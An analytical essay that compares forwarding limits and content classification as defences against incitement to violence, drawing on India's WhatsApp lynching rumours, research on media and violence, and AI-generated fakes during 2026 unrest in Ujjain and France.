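# Slowing the spread or detecting the content: two defences against AI-generated incitement to violence

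## What incitement, friction and content classification mean

Companies that carry messages between people have two broad ways to limit material that urges or provokes violence. They can make every message harder to pass on, or they can look for the harmful messages and remove them or show them to fewer people. Suppose a video is spreading in a town where two communities are already tense. It shows dead children, and a voice falsely blames strangers who have supposedly come to steal more. The messaging company could limit how many chats a user can forward any message to, which would slow the video but also slow wedding invitations and flood warnings. Or it could search for the video itself, which would leave other messages alone but require a person or a program to recognise the video as harmful, and quickly. Cheap AI-generated text, images and video make the choice more pressing.

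### Incitement and its neighbours

For a platform, incitement is a message that urges, or is likely to provoke, violence against a person or group. During the ethnic violence after Kenya's elections, radio broadcasts called on the Kalenjin, the "people of the milk", to "take out the weeds in our midst", meaning the rival Kikuyu. *Words of Violence* (Buyse, 2014), a study of how speech contributes to conflict, uses the broadcasts to show that such metaphors are dangerous when the audience understands them.

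International law defines incitement more narrowly. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the Rabat Plan of Action, recommendations that experts adopted in Morocco in 2012. The plan cites a definition of incitement as statements about national, racial or religious groups that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against their members. It proposes a six-part test for criminal cases: the context, the speaker's standing, intent, content and form, the extent of the speech, and the likelihood of harm. According to Faith4Rights' *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022), a statement must meet all six parts. Neither recklessness nor merely circulating material is enough.

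Those conditions suit a court deciding whether to punish someone, but they fit forwarded rumours badly. A parent who passes on a kidnapping warning may sincerely want to protect the neighbours' children, so a message can be likely to get a stranger killed even if nobody who forwarded it had the intent a prosecutor must prove. "Strangers" are also not a national, racial or religious group. The wider sense therefore drops the requirements about intent and group, and keeps the likelihood of violence.

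Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. It can overlap with incitement, but it need not involve violence. Misleading editing can also make a speech seem to incite violence. The India Forum (2021) describes how police based a charge sheet against the Indian activist Umar Khalid on television reports that used an edited clip of a speech. When Khalid's lawyer played the whole speech in court, it sounded more like a call for unity than an incitement to violence.

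In The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), the legal scholar Susan Benesch defines hate speech as speech that attacks or denigrates people because they belong to a group, though she warns that definitions vary a lot. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Mathew and colleagues, 2021) includes an Indian WhatsApp post that declares hatred of Islam and calls a group of clerics traitors, but does not call for any action. United Nations guidance that the Carter Center quotes allows states, under strict conditions, to restrict some hate speech that falls short of incitement.

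Benesch's own term is dangerous speech, which means any expression, including words and images, that can make its audience more likely to attack members of another group or to approve when others do. A claim that the people across the river are arming for an attack would qualify even if it contained no hateful words. The practical guide of the Dangerous Speech Project, which Benesch founded, stresses that the definition concerns risk, because it is rarely possible to know that speech caused a violent act. Dangerous speech can also precede violence by longer than incitement can. At the trial of Rwandan media executives, a witness compared a radio station's broadcasts before and during the 1994 genocide to spreading petrol through the country little by little.

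Fear speech, a concept Buyse introduced, presents a group as an existential threat, often without insults or a call to act. Another post that Saha and colleagues collected warns that three Indian states are about to turn Islamic and asks Hindus to show their unity by sharing the message. The imaginary kidnapping video is false, frightening and likely to provoke violence, but it need not be hate speech.

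### Why Arun calls the lynching rumours incitement

The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2019), in *On WhatsApp, Rumours, and Lynchings*, separates two problems with rumours on WhatsApp, disinformation and incitement to violence. Arun holds that the rumours behind India's lynchings, in which crowds killed people they took for child kidnappers, are better classified as incitement. Saha and colleagues take the underlying point to be that content intended to cause harm is more dangerous than misinformation in general.

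Intent is a weak basis for the classification, however, at least for the people who forward messages. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that older users in India often forwarded misinformation because they respected and trusted the sender, and that some users felt a duty to share at tense moments. A better argument for Arun's classification is that the danger does not depend on falsehood. The Dangerous Speech Project holds that dangerous speech can be equally effective whether it is accurate, false or exaggerated. Videos of mobs attacking suspected child abductors, which a fact-checker would have had to pass as genuine, circulated for weeks in the Indian state of Tripura before new killings there, according to The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs. The journal reported that people came to treat the attacks as proof that kidnappers existed.

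Labelling a message disinformation or incitement changes the remedy. The natural response to disinformation is a correction, which succeeds if people end up believing the truth. The aim against incitement is to keep the message from reaching an angry crowd before the police or the village elders do. The two responses are compatible, and a convincing correction that arrived in time would have removed the crowds' motive. But a correction has to persuade frightened people within a few hours, while a defence against incitement can work without persuading them.

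### What each defence has to know

Friction is any measure that makes passing a message on slower or harder without judging its content. The best-known form is the forwarding cap, a limit on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. To enforce a cap, an app has to detect that a user pressed "forward" and count the chats they picked.

Content classification means that people or machines judge a message by what it says or shows, then act on the result. This requires access to the message's words and pictures, an understanding of the local language and its code words, and often some knowledge of who is talking to whom. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, no feature of the content is enough by itself to identify dangerous speech, because the danger also depends heavily on the speaker, the audience and the timing.

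This difference is decisive on WhatsApp because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, so the platform cannot inspect its content. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) studied Indian groups with a median of 104 members, all of whom can read each message sent to their group. They call machine detection of harmful messages there "virtually impossible". That is true of scanning on the company's servers, but somewhat too strong in general, since a recipient can still report a message and software on the phone could in principle examine it.

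Some measures look like a mixture of friction and content classification. A reader can sort them by what the platform knew when it chose which messages to act on.

- WhatsApp sets a tighter limit for messages that have already passed through many hands. This singles out some messages, but by a count of earlier forwards and not by their meaning, so it is friction.
- A cap on videos alone would be a closer call. Video made up 86.9% of the hateful items that Liu and colleagues identified, so the cap would fall heavily on hate speech. It would still be friction, because the app would check only the type of file.
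- A delay that a classifier triggers is classification, although the user experiences it as friction. The content decides who waits. Such a delay inherits all the classifier's mistakes, but a mistaken delay does less damage than a mistaken deletion.
- Blocking copies of a video that moderators have already identified is classification too: people judge it once, and software matches the copies.

Break-glass measures are temporary emergency changes that a platform makes to ranking and sharing during a crisis. They can be friction, such as limiting all reshares in a city for three days, or classification, such as setting a filter to remove posts on weaker evidence than usual.

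### Measuring spread and accuracy

A cascade is the tree of forwards or reshares that grows from one original message. Liu and colleagues estimated the shape of such trees from more than five million messages donated by 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh. They saw perhaps 2% of the groups a message passed through and inferred the rest from a model in which each group passes an item to *b* further groups, over *h* layers. They estimated *b* = 3.78 and *h* = 4.89 for hateful items, compared with 3.47 and 4.77 for harmless items that had also spread widely.

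These small gaps compound. A full tree contains 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*h*</sup> groups, or roughly 900 for the hateful averages and 530 for the harmless ones. The totals are less certain than the ranking, because in the researchers' simulations the method overestimated the depth of short cascades by about 23% at that sampling rate.

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new people who forward a message for each person who forwards it. At *R* = 1.5, a hundred forwarders lead to 150 more, then 225, and the message keeps growing until it runs out of new people. At *R* = 0.8 the hundred lead to 80, then 64, and the message dies out after about 500 forwarders in all. In the simplest case *R* is a product:

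*R* = chats per forwarder × new readers per chat × share of readers who forward

If each person who forwards a message sends it to five chats with ten new readers in each, and each reader has a 3% chance of forwarding it, *R* is 1.5. A cap of two chats lowers *R* to 0.6, and a filter that stopped 40% of all copies would lower it to 0.9, both below the threshold of 1. These numbers are illustrative, and both calculations oversimplify. Users can get around the cap by forwarding the same message several times. Filters tend to recognise a video and stop most of its copies, or miss it and stop none, so they seldom stop a random 40%.

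Recall is the share of harmful messages that a defence catches. If ten inciting videos are circulating and a filter finds six, its recall is 60%. Precision is the share of the messages a defence acts on that are harmful. The Indian data give a real figure for the precision of a limit on much-forwarded messages. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 items that carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" mark and labelled 111 as hate speech, 401 as misinformation and 116 as propaganda, with no separate label for incitement. The mark therefore has a precision of 5.5% for hate speech and about 31% for all three kinds of harm combined. Precision this low would be indefensible in a filter that deletes messages, but it may be acceptable in a limit that leaves every message readable and still lets people pass it on one chat at a time.

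### Two questions that "detection" blurs

"Detecting" dangerous AI content can mean determining whether a message incites violence or whether AI made it. The second is called AI-origin detection. Synthetic incitement is material that incites violence and whose text, images, audio or video were made partly or entirely by AI.

Neither answer determines the other. Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India* describes a video that, according to local police, helped stoke fear before a crowd killed five men in the village of Rainpada. It showed real photographs of dead children, which had nothing to do with kidnappers in India, while a voiceover warned parents about child snatchers. The Round Table says another clip first set off the kidnapping panic. That clip came from a Pakistani child-safety film in which a child is snatched and then returned, but the version that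 reached India left out the return.

| | AI made some or all of it | AI played no part |
|---|---|---|
| It incites | A generated video of a kidnapping that never happened, with a call to catch the culprits | The Rainpada video; the recut Pakistani film |
| It does not incite | A "good morning" card from an image generator | A family's wedding photographs |

A flawless detector of AI-generated content would have let both Indian videos through and flagged the greeting card. Origin can still be useful evidence. If a video is presented as footage of an attack, proof that AI generated it shows viewers that it isn't. But that proof does not show a platform whether the video is likely to get anyone hurt.

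### From production to violence

Between the making of a message and an attack lie several steps, and each defence reaches only some of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where friction acts | Where classification acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Someone films, recuts or generates the material | Nowhere | An AI company can refuse to generate it |
| Exposure | Copies reach people, and some of them forward it | Fewer copies, arriving later | Removal or demotion of the copies it recognises |
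| Belief | Readers accept the threat and begin to see violence as defence | Indirectly: fewer repetitions, more time for a correction | A warning attached to the message |
| Gathering | People call one another to a place | Only on calls that travel as forwards | Removal of explicit calls to assemble |
| Violence | The crowd attacks | Nowhere | Removal of footage that could start another round |

The Dangerous Speech Project lists four ways to interfere with dangerous speech: persuading people not to produce it, limiting its spread, teaching audiences to recognise it, and answering it. Friction and classification mainly do the second, by reducing people's exposure to it, and neither addresses the quarrel that made the town tense. Buyse draws on anthropologists who hold that a conflict must first exist and come to seem important, and that people must then imagine violence as legitimate before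 they commit it. Rumours help them imagine it that way. According to research Buyse cites, rioters often see themselves as acting in self-defence against an attack that somebody made up. An article in Dawn suggests that India's lynchings may have had much more to do with incitement in a divided society than with an app.

The stages also run at different speeds. Rumours had circulated around Rainpada for about a week before the killings, long enough for slowing their spread or removing them late to matter. A crowd can form within minutes through shouting and phone calls, which a forwarding cap does not limit. People do not always go through the stages in order, and someone who forwards a warning out of duty may never have decided whether it is true. The stages can also repeat. A report by LSE found that mobs use WhatsApp to mobilise and to defend and document their attacks, so footage of one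 attack becomes exposure for the next.

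## How far rumours cause violence

Friction and content classification both reduce the number of people who see a message, so neither can prevent an attack that would have happened without the message. Kidnapping rumours clearly came before the Indian lynchings, but it is harder to tell how many of the killings depended on them, and harder still to tell how many depended on rumours spread by phone rather than by word of mouth.

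### Counting the lynchings of 2017 and 2018

The wave of attacks seems to have started in May 2017, when mobs near the industrial town of Jamshedpur, in the eastern state of Jharkhand, murdered seven people they suspected of abducting children. The broadcaster NDTV found only isolated cases in earlier press reports. The attacks peaked a year later. In Tamil Nadu in May 2018, a family driving to a temple stopped to ask for directions. A grandmother there grew suspicious and called her son, who raised the alarm. A crowd was waiting at the next village and beat one of the family, 65-year-old Rukmani, to death. According to WRAL TechWire, police had toured the area for weeks telling people that the rumours were false. That June, a mob in the north-east killed an official "rumour buster" (Sturdee, 2018, *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings*).

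The Indian government said it kept no count of lynchings, so the totals come from journalists and researchers. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* has the strictest count. BBC staff searched more than 30 million English-language articles, narrowed them to 6,000 incidents and kept only deaths that several outlets had reported. Sophos News' *WhatsApp limits message forwarding in response to lynchings* quotes a larger count from the newspaper Business Standard, and the political scientist Niraja Gopal Jayal gives a similar one. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp — And Destroyed A Village* counts only lynchings that public officials blamed on WhatsApp. The longest series comes from FactChecker, an Indian database whose figures Scroll.in published.

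| Source | Period | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | 23, all fatal | 31 |
| Business Standard, in Sophos News | 18 months to July 2018 | 69 | 33 |
| Jayal | January 2017 to mid-2018 | About 70 | 36 |
| BuzzFeed News | From May 2018 | 16, all blamed on WhatsApp | 29 |
| FactChecker, in Scroll.in | 2012 to August 2019 | 87, of which 69 in 2018 | 44 |

Most of the difference between the counts of 23 and about 70 attacks comes from non-fatal attacks. The BBC and FactChecker relied on the English-language press, which probably misses attacks in remote districts.

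The counts differ much more on WhatsApp's role. Jayal cites an analysis that traced 24 attacks to WhatsApp, 34 to social media, 10 to mere suspicion and 6 to rumours that had spread in other ways. WhatsApp therefore accounts for about a third of the 74 cases, or 78% if every "social media" rumour also spread through the app. Business Standard's figures link it to at least 18 of 69 attacks, roughly a quarter. Yet officials blamed WhatsApp for 29 deaths in a few months of 2018, nearly equal to the BBC's total for two years.

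Neither kind of figure shows whether rumours caused the violence. After a lynching, the police can learn that the attackers had watched kidnapping videos, but not whether they would have attacked without them. In Rainpada, where a mob killed five men in July 2018, the suspects told police that they had acted after watching such videos. But a member of the village council, who owned only a basic phone and could not read, had heard the same rumours for months from neighbours and their children. A student from a nearby village told BuzzFeed News that people who had moved away sent the warnings to village groups, and that the warnings then spread by word of mouth. A measure that acts on phones might have stopped the rumour from reaching Rainpada, but once it had arrived, villagers could spread it without phones.

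### Half an hour in Murki

The killing of Mohammed Azam Ahmed, a 32-year-old software engineer from Hyderabad, involved both a slow rumour and a very fast call to action. On 13 July 2018 Azam and four friends were visiting Handikera, a village in Karnataka where one of them, Mohammed Afroz, had relatives. The order of events is fairly clear, but the clock times conflict. A survivor told The Quint's *He Begged for Life, They Didn't Listen* that the friends reached a nearby lake at about 4 pm, while The Hindu's *Bidar attack* (2018) reports that villagers were lying in wait for them further on at around 3.30.

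On the way to the lake, one of the friends threw chocolates from the car to children walking home from school. The car was new and bright red, and it had no number plate. While the group took photographs by the water, three men walked up and began letting the air out of the tyres. When the friends objected, the men called them child kidnappers. Afroz phoned an uncle, who came and vouched for them, but the crowd kept growing and began to throw stones.

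The half hour began when someone sent a video of the argument to "Mother Murki", a WhatsApp group of about 180 people named after the next village, and told members not to let the people in the red car escape. Azam and two of the others had meanwhile driven off in the car towards Murki, five or six kilometres away. Someone in the crowd also phoned a friend in Murki and told him to watch for the car, according to Bathini's *How WhatsApp helped turn an Indian village into a lynch mob*. The Hindu's *Mob kills Hyderabadi in Bidar, injures three friends* (2018) reports that villagers blocked the road with a fallen tree and boulders "in a few minutes".

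The car crashed at the roadblock and overturned in a ditch. Afroz, who had stayed behind and thought the trouble was over, heard about the crash within five minutes. Villagers smashed the windows and dragged Azam out with a rope. NDTV's *We Pleaded, They Were Determined* reports that the police arrived in about 15 minutes, but with only four or five officers. Estimates of the crowd range from 200 to 2,000. An inspector begged the attackers to stop, and officers protected Azam's two companions, but reinforcements had to come from a town 22 kilometres away. Azam died on the way to hospital. Sophos News, citing The Indian Express, reports that the lynching happened within 30 minutes of the WhatsApp message.

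A forwarding cap would have done very little in that half hour. One post in one group was enough for the video to reach the people who blocked the road, and a phone call carried the same warning. A classifier would have needed access to an encrypted message and would have had to identify an accusation against some men in a red car as incitement, all before the car had travelled six kilometres.

The months before the attack offered more opportunity. Villagers in Murki told Reuters that they had long been hearing about kidnapping gangs (*He looked like a terrorist!*, Arab News, 2018). Videos of mutilated children were circulating across India with requests to share them as widely as possible. Police knew of no kidnapping in or around Murki, though the fear had some basis nationally, since a government website listed about 250,000 children as missing over five years. Without those months of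 warnings, a stranger handing out chocolates might have aroused much less suspicion.

Rumour may not have been the only reason the crowd targeted these men. Explaining the attack to Reuters, a village elder said that one of Azam's friends, a Qatari, had a beard and looked like a terrorist. The News Minute's *In lynching a techie on suspicion of child lifting* (2018) reports that other villagers insisted religion had nothing to do with the attack.

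### Prejudice, trust and organised mobs

Early reports often blamed the lynchings on poorly educated people who were new to the internet and believed whatever they saw. Banaji and Bhat tested that explanation in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics study funded by an award from WhatsApp. Between November 2018 and August 2019, the team interviewed experts, ran focus groups in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, and analysed forwarded messages. The focus groups included rural and urban users, some of them illiterate, with a range of political views.

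Banaji and Bhat concluded that in most cases of misinformation connected to mob violence, people shared it out of prejudice and ideology more than ignorance. Technically skilled Hindu men of the upper and middle castes were the most likely to pass on hateful material, while lower-caste, Muslim and rural users with weaker digital skills were less likely to forward it. Checking a message did not always help, because television news and politicians' speeches often repeated the same stereotypes.

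That finding mainly concerns attacks on minorities, such as the killing of Muslims whom Hindu vigilantes accused of slaughtering or smuggling cows. The researchers found that a general mistrust of strangers, along with users' trust in whoever had sent the warning, lay behind the kidnapping rumours. Jayal makes a similar distinction, noting that the victims of the kidnapping lynchings came from no particular community, while every victim of cow-related attacks in 2018 up to the time of writing was Muslim. Rumours set off nearly all of the kidnapping attacks but only about half of the cow-related ones.

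Organisation matters as well. Some of the mobs that assembled through WhatsApp formed around existing vigilante groups. Banaji and Bhat expected such groups to find ways around any technical limit, but still recommended that WhatsApp let users share to only one group at a time, at least during elections and other tense periods.

Focus groups are a good way to learn how people explain their own behaviour, but finding out how many attacks would have happened in the same villages with fewer messages requires a comparison.

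### Comparing places with more and less exposure

Researchers cannot ethically expose a random half of a country's villages to incitement, so the best studies compare places that by chance received more of it with places that received less.

In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority, but hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared participation in the genocide across villages with better and worse reception. It estimated that the broadcasts accounted for 51,000 perpetrators, or about 10% of the violence. An earlier version of the paper, which measured participation by prosecutions, estimated that full coverage of a village raised violence there by 65 to 77%. The national share is much lower because many places had poor reception or none.

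The broadcasts caused more militia violence through spillovers into neighbouring villages than through their direct effect, so a message can lead to attacks by people who never heard it. The effect also did not rise in proportion to coverage, which suggests that people were more willing to join in when they expected others to.

The design has weaknesses, since people within range of a transmitter did not necessarily listen and prosecutions are an imperfect record of who killed. The larger problem is that RTLM is hard to compare with WhatsApp, because it broadcast during a genocide that the state was organising, with militias ready to act. A rumour in a village WhatsApp group has no such organisation behind it, although it does come from a friend.

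Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) applied the same kind of reasoning to social media in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, a study of attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostile posts about refugees became more common on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in municipalities with heavier social media use than in otherwise similar ones. That difference largely disappeared during internet and Facebook outages. Outages are a useful test because they interrupt people's exposure without changing what they think of refugees. But Müller and Schwarz had to infer local exposure from how many people followed certain pages, and could not see whether any attacker had read a post.

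*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2019) studies the Russian social network VKontakte, which caught on sooner in cities that happened to have sent students to its founder's university while he was there. Ethnic hate crime rose where more people used the network, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people coordinate attacks as well as persuading them.

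The most relevant recent study, *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025), analysed 22.4 million posts from Koo, an Indian social network popular with Hindu nationalists. Posts with divisive religious slogans tended to come before attacks on minorities, while conciliatory posts were associated with fewer attacks. Many of the divisive posts only praised Hindu gods, so a filter for hateful words would have missed them. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, the study also found that the statistical connection between posts and violence disappeared when the government shut down the internet.

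That result supports a causal link, but three things weaken the evidence. Governments switch off the internet where they expect trouble, often while sending in police. A shutdown also makes it harder to report attacks. And if nobody in a district can post, the correlation between posts and violence there will disappear even if the violence doesn't fall.

Other studies found little effect. *When Facebook Is the Internet* used mobile coverage to estimate who could access Facebook in Myanmar, where a hate campaign on the platform had reached a large audience. Access was not associated with more or worse ethnic conflict, except during the Rohingya crisis, where the evidence was only suggestive. The study measured access rather than exposure to particular posts, so averaging could have hidden a real effect of the worst material. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025) compared online demand for various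 conspiracy theories with hate crimes. Most of the theories had no clear connection to the crimes. A few did, but the study could not establish which came first, and an attack can easily prompt people to look for material about the group involved.

Together, these studies make it hard to believe that messages never cause violence. The effects seem largest where hostility already exists and people can act together. None of the studies isolates the effect of a forwarded rumour about kidnappers.

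### Why Facebook's staff saw no causal link

Facebook's *Recommendation* (2020) appears to contradict this. In it, the company's policy staff wrote in November 2020 that research "has not identified evidence of a causal linkage" between incitement on social media and offline violence. They added that practical and ethical constraints limited rigorous research, and that some studies had found causal effects of media content on public behaviour such as protest.

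The statement is defensible if it means nobody had shown that a post calling for violence caused a particular kind of attack. It is too strong as a summary of what was known about social media and violence. Müller and Schwarz had already circulated their German results as a working paper, and the Russian study was also out. Neither study isolated the effect of explicit calls for violence, but both found that social media could raise the number of hate crimes. The lack of proof is also weak evidence that there is no effect, because experiments in this field are mostly impossible.

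The document concerns Facebook's review of an exemption that let users threaten people whom news reports or similar sources had described as violent criminals. A post saying "Let's kill them" could stay up if its targets fitted that description. Many of the outside experts the company consulted feared that the exemption would encourage vigilantes. The staff recommended removing direct calls to action but still letting users say that an offender deserved to die. They proposed this tighter rule without waiting for proof of causation, which seems reasonable when people could be lynched.

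### Internet shutdowns as extreme friction

A government that shuts down the internet stops every online message, whatever its content. If less exposure reliably meant less violence, the effect should be clearest during shutdowns.

In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak compared daily records of protest in Indian states during 2016 with the dates of internet shutdowns. Violent protest increased during blackouts, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak argues that a peaceful demonstration takes more coordination than a riot, and that people lose this coordination when they lose the internet.

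The evidence from the lynchings is only anecdotal. Officials cut the internet in some districts in 2018, and Sturdee reported that blackouts, patrols and awareness campaigns had had limited success. Jayal points out that India had more shutdowns than any other country that year and that rumours were still leading to violence. This does not prove that shutdowns failed, because they tend to follow trouble and nobody knows what would have happened in the same districts with the internet on.

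Rydzak's results and those of Schutte and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measure different kinds of violence. Rydzak counts violent protests, which are often directed at the government, while Schutte and colleagues follow attacks on religious minorities. A blackout could weaken the effect of divisive posts on attacks against minorities and still make violent protests worse.

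Nor does either study say much about a forwarding cap, for several reasons.

- A shutdown also blocks corrections, news and messages from relatives. A parent who has heard about kidnappers cannot go online to find out that the story is false. A cap slows the correction too, but leaves people able to look for one.
- People notice a shutdown. It can convince them that something terrible is happening, or make them angry with the government. Most users will meet a cap only when they try to forward something to many chats.
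- A shutdown stops original posts as well as forwards. The video of the red car could not have reached the Murki group over a dead connection, though the phone call would still have got through if the voice network was working.
- Governments usually impose shutdowns late, in places that are already tense. A cap is in force everywhere, including in the quiet weeks when a rumour is just starting.

The first two differences suggest that a cap would do less harm than a shutdown. The third suggests it would also do less good in an emergency, and the fourth that it might do more good beforehand. Evidence about shutdowns therefore cannot settle whether mild friction works, though it does show that cutting communication does not necessarily calm a situation.

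### The most that less exposure could achieve

If friction and classification work only by reducing exposure, neither can prevent more than the share of attacks that would not have happened without the messages. For example, if removing every copy of a message would prevent a tenth of the violence, removing half the copies cannot prevent more than a tenth.

A defence against Rwandan radio could have prevented at most about 10% of the violence. The limit was probably much higher for the kidnapping lynchings, because the rumour itself supplied the accusation. If the press correctly traced 58 of the 74 attacks to WhatsApp or other social media, and none of those would have happened otherwise, a perfect defence across all platforms could have prevented 78% of the attacks. A perfect defence on WhatsApp alone could have prevented 32%, counting only the attacks that the analysis linked to it by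 name. Both figures assume that word of mouth would not have replaced the blocked messages, but the Rainpada case suggests that it sometimes would have. The figures could also be too low, because reporters may have missed the part that phones played in some of the remaining attacks.

The effect of a partial cut in rumours depends on how crowds form. If attacks fell in proportion to exposure, halving the rumours on WhatsApp would have prevented about 16% of the 74 attacks, or 12 of them. The Rwandan results give reason to doubt this proportionality. As an invented example, suppose a mob forms only when at least 30 villagers believe a rumour. In a mildly worried village where the rumour would have convinced 50 people, halving that number leaves 25 and prevents the attack. In a terrified village where it would have convinced 200, 100 believers remain and the attack goes ahead.

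Some violence does not depend on a message circulating widely. *Facebook, Telegram, and the Ongoing Struggle Against Online Hate Speech* (Crystal, 2023) distinguishes four ways in which social media can contribute to harm: changing people's attitudes, stirring up those who already hold dangerous views, helping people to coordinate, and helping governments to watch and repress their critics. Slowing a message acts mainly on the first two. In Myanmar after the 2021 coup, a Telegram channel with more than 73,000 subscribers published the personal details of alleged opponents of the army, and arrests sometimes followed soon after. Such a post needs to reach only one soldier to cause harm, so only removing it very early, or stopping the channel, would help.

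Even a large benefit from forwarding limits would be hard to detect in the statistics. WhatsApp had about 200 million users in India, and the BBC verified 23 fatal attacks in two years, so almost everyone who received a kidnapping rumour took no part in a killing. The attacks also came in bursts. In FactChecker's data, 94% of the 2018 attacks fell between May and July, and WhatsApp announced its first Indian forwarding limit on 20 July. The decline that followed could have resulted from the limit, from the arrests and publicity, or from the panic ending on its own. In August 2019, with forwarding limits in place, rumours of child kidnappers returned in the state of Bihar, and mobs there killed five people in a month.

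## What AI-generated material has done in recent unrest

The people who spread India's kidnapping rumours used re-edited films and photographs of unrelated tragedies. Anyone can now generate a picture to fit a rumour. AI images circulated around the clashes over a mosque in the Indian city of Ujjain in September 2026 and the French riots a month later. Neither case shows AI material causing violence that would not otherwise have happened. The protesters in Ujjain were opposing a real demolition, and the most inflammatory French fakes were presented as scenes from riots that had already begun.

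### Ujjain: a real demolition and a police accusation

Ujjain is preparing for Simhastha 2028, a Hindu festival that draws huge crowds of pilgrims. IANS's *Fresh stone pelting in Ujjain over Shahi Masjid portion demolition* (2026) reports that the authorities were widening 900 metres of road for the festival, and that a piece of the Shahi Masjid mosque about nine feet long and four feet wide was in the way. The mosque's managers said the building was more than a hundred years old. The removal of that piece led to clashes on Monday 28 September, the day the state's High Court was due to hear a related case.

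People had gathered at the mosque overnight to oppose the work, according to The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh* (2026). On Monday, according to police, protesters threw stones at officers, who responded with tear gas and a baton charge. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026) reports that six police officers were hurt and about 2,500 were on duty. Meanwhile, some members of the Muslim community had reportedly begun taking down the disputed section themselves.

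The police opened a case against ten people that day, five of them social media influencers. By Tuesday there were eight cases and more than 30 people accused, according to Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026). In its headline, the Hindi newspaper blames rumours and short videos with messages such as "the JCB has come, get to the mosque" (a JCB is an excavator). The newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that AI-made images and videos also played a part, alongside misleading messages. The police accuse people of urging others to gather at the site and of comparing the demolition to that of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd destroyed in 1992.

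These accusations come from an interested party. If influencers and AI images were responsible, less of the blame falls on the police, who had used force on the crowd, or on the decision to start work on the day of a court hearing. Nai Dunia asks in another report's headline whether the trouble was an intelligence failure or a planned provocation. A police case in India begins with a first information report, which records an allegation so that officers can investigate it. This record does not establish when an image appeared, how many people saw it or whether any of them threw a stone.

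The accusations also cover very different kinds of message. The comparison with the Babri Masjid is an opinion, however inflammatory. The warning about the excavator, which may have been true, has the most obvious connection to the crowd because people could learn from it where to go. Making it required no AI.

Generated images could still have made things worse. A picture of the whole mosque in ruins, for example, would have given people a much stronger reason to come than the loss of 36 square feet. But to change the outcome, such a picture would have had to draw people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or make those already there more violent. The police allegation is compatible with either effect but does not show that either occurred.

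Ujjain is also a hard case for content classification. Deleting the excavator videos would have removed a call to assemble before a clash, but it would also have deprived the people most affected by a demolition of news about it while a court was still due to hear the matter.

### Fakes and real footage in the French riots

The French unrest began with protests over living costs and schools. AsiaOne's *Macron slams as 'stupid' claims by Trump and others blaming Muslim migrants* (2026) describes anger over fuel and food prices, and pupils' complaints about run-down buildings, staff shortages and school days that often last from 8 am to 6 pm. On Saturday 17 October the protests turned into widespread rioting and looting, and the authorities imposed curfews in parts of several cities.

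Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées... l’IA s’invite*, reports that popular accounts had been mixing AI images with real photographs since the middle of the month. One image showed a nonexistent girl at a march with a placard full of spelling mistakes. It ridiculed the students but did not incite anyone to attack them. Elected officials and a police union shared such images without checking them.

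A more dangerous picture showed an elderly couple in their underwear. An Israeli account posted it on X on 17 October, saying it showed a Parisian couple near the presidential palace. Summers explains in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that the original post carried an AI-content flag, but other users reshared the image without it, as evidence that rioters had stripped and robbed the pair. An Australian man then presented the image in a video as a humiliation for Western civilisation. One post with the image had more than three million views by 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office said it had received no reports of such an attack.

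An even more popular fake was a video of "illegal migrants" hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower. Lee and Summers's *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* found that it had more than six million views on X. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) exposed a similar fake picture, which also showed fireworks.

Old footage circulated alongside the AI material. Full Fact's *Old video shared as French student protests* (2026) traced a clip of police with shields and batons to March 2023 or earlier. *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* (Zaki, 2026) describes footage from Albania that people passed off as French. A Chinese state radio report, *真相来了 |“粉红豹”现身法国骚乱现场？* (李, 2026), collected several more examples.

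| What the posts claimed to show | What the material was | Checked or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| An elderly couple whom rioters had stripped and robbed | An image made with OpenAI's software | Summers |
| Migrants' flags on the Eiffel Tower | An AI video | Lee and Summers |
| The Pink Panther confronting riot police | Images from an Instagram account that puts cartoon characters into imaginary riots | 李 |
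| Looters emptying a French sports shop | Real footage of a Nike store in Los Angeles, November 2023 | Lee and Summers |
| Looted goods on sale in the street | Real footage of street vendors in Madrid, posted five days before the riots | Lee and Summers |
| Protesters storming the Paris stock exchange | Real footage of a pension protest, April 2023 | 李 |

The fake pictures of the couple and the flags were shared as scenes from the riots, so they probably appeared too late to help start them. By the following Wednesday, the picture of the couple had reached millions of people, yet France had had two quiet nights in a row. Curfews and policing may explain the calm, so it does not prove that the picture was harmless.

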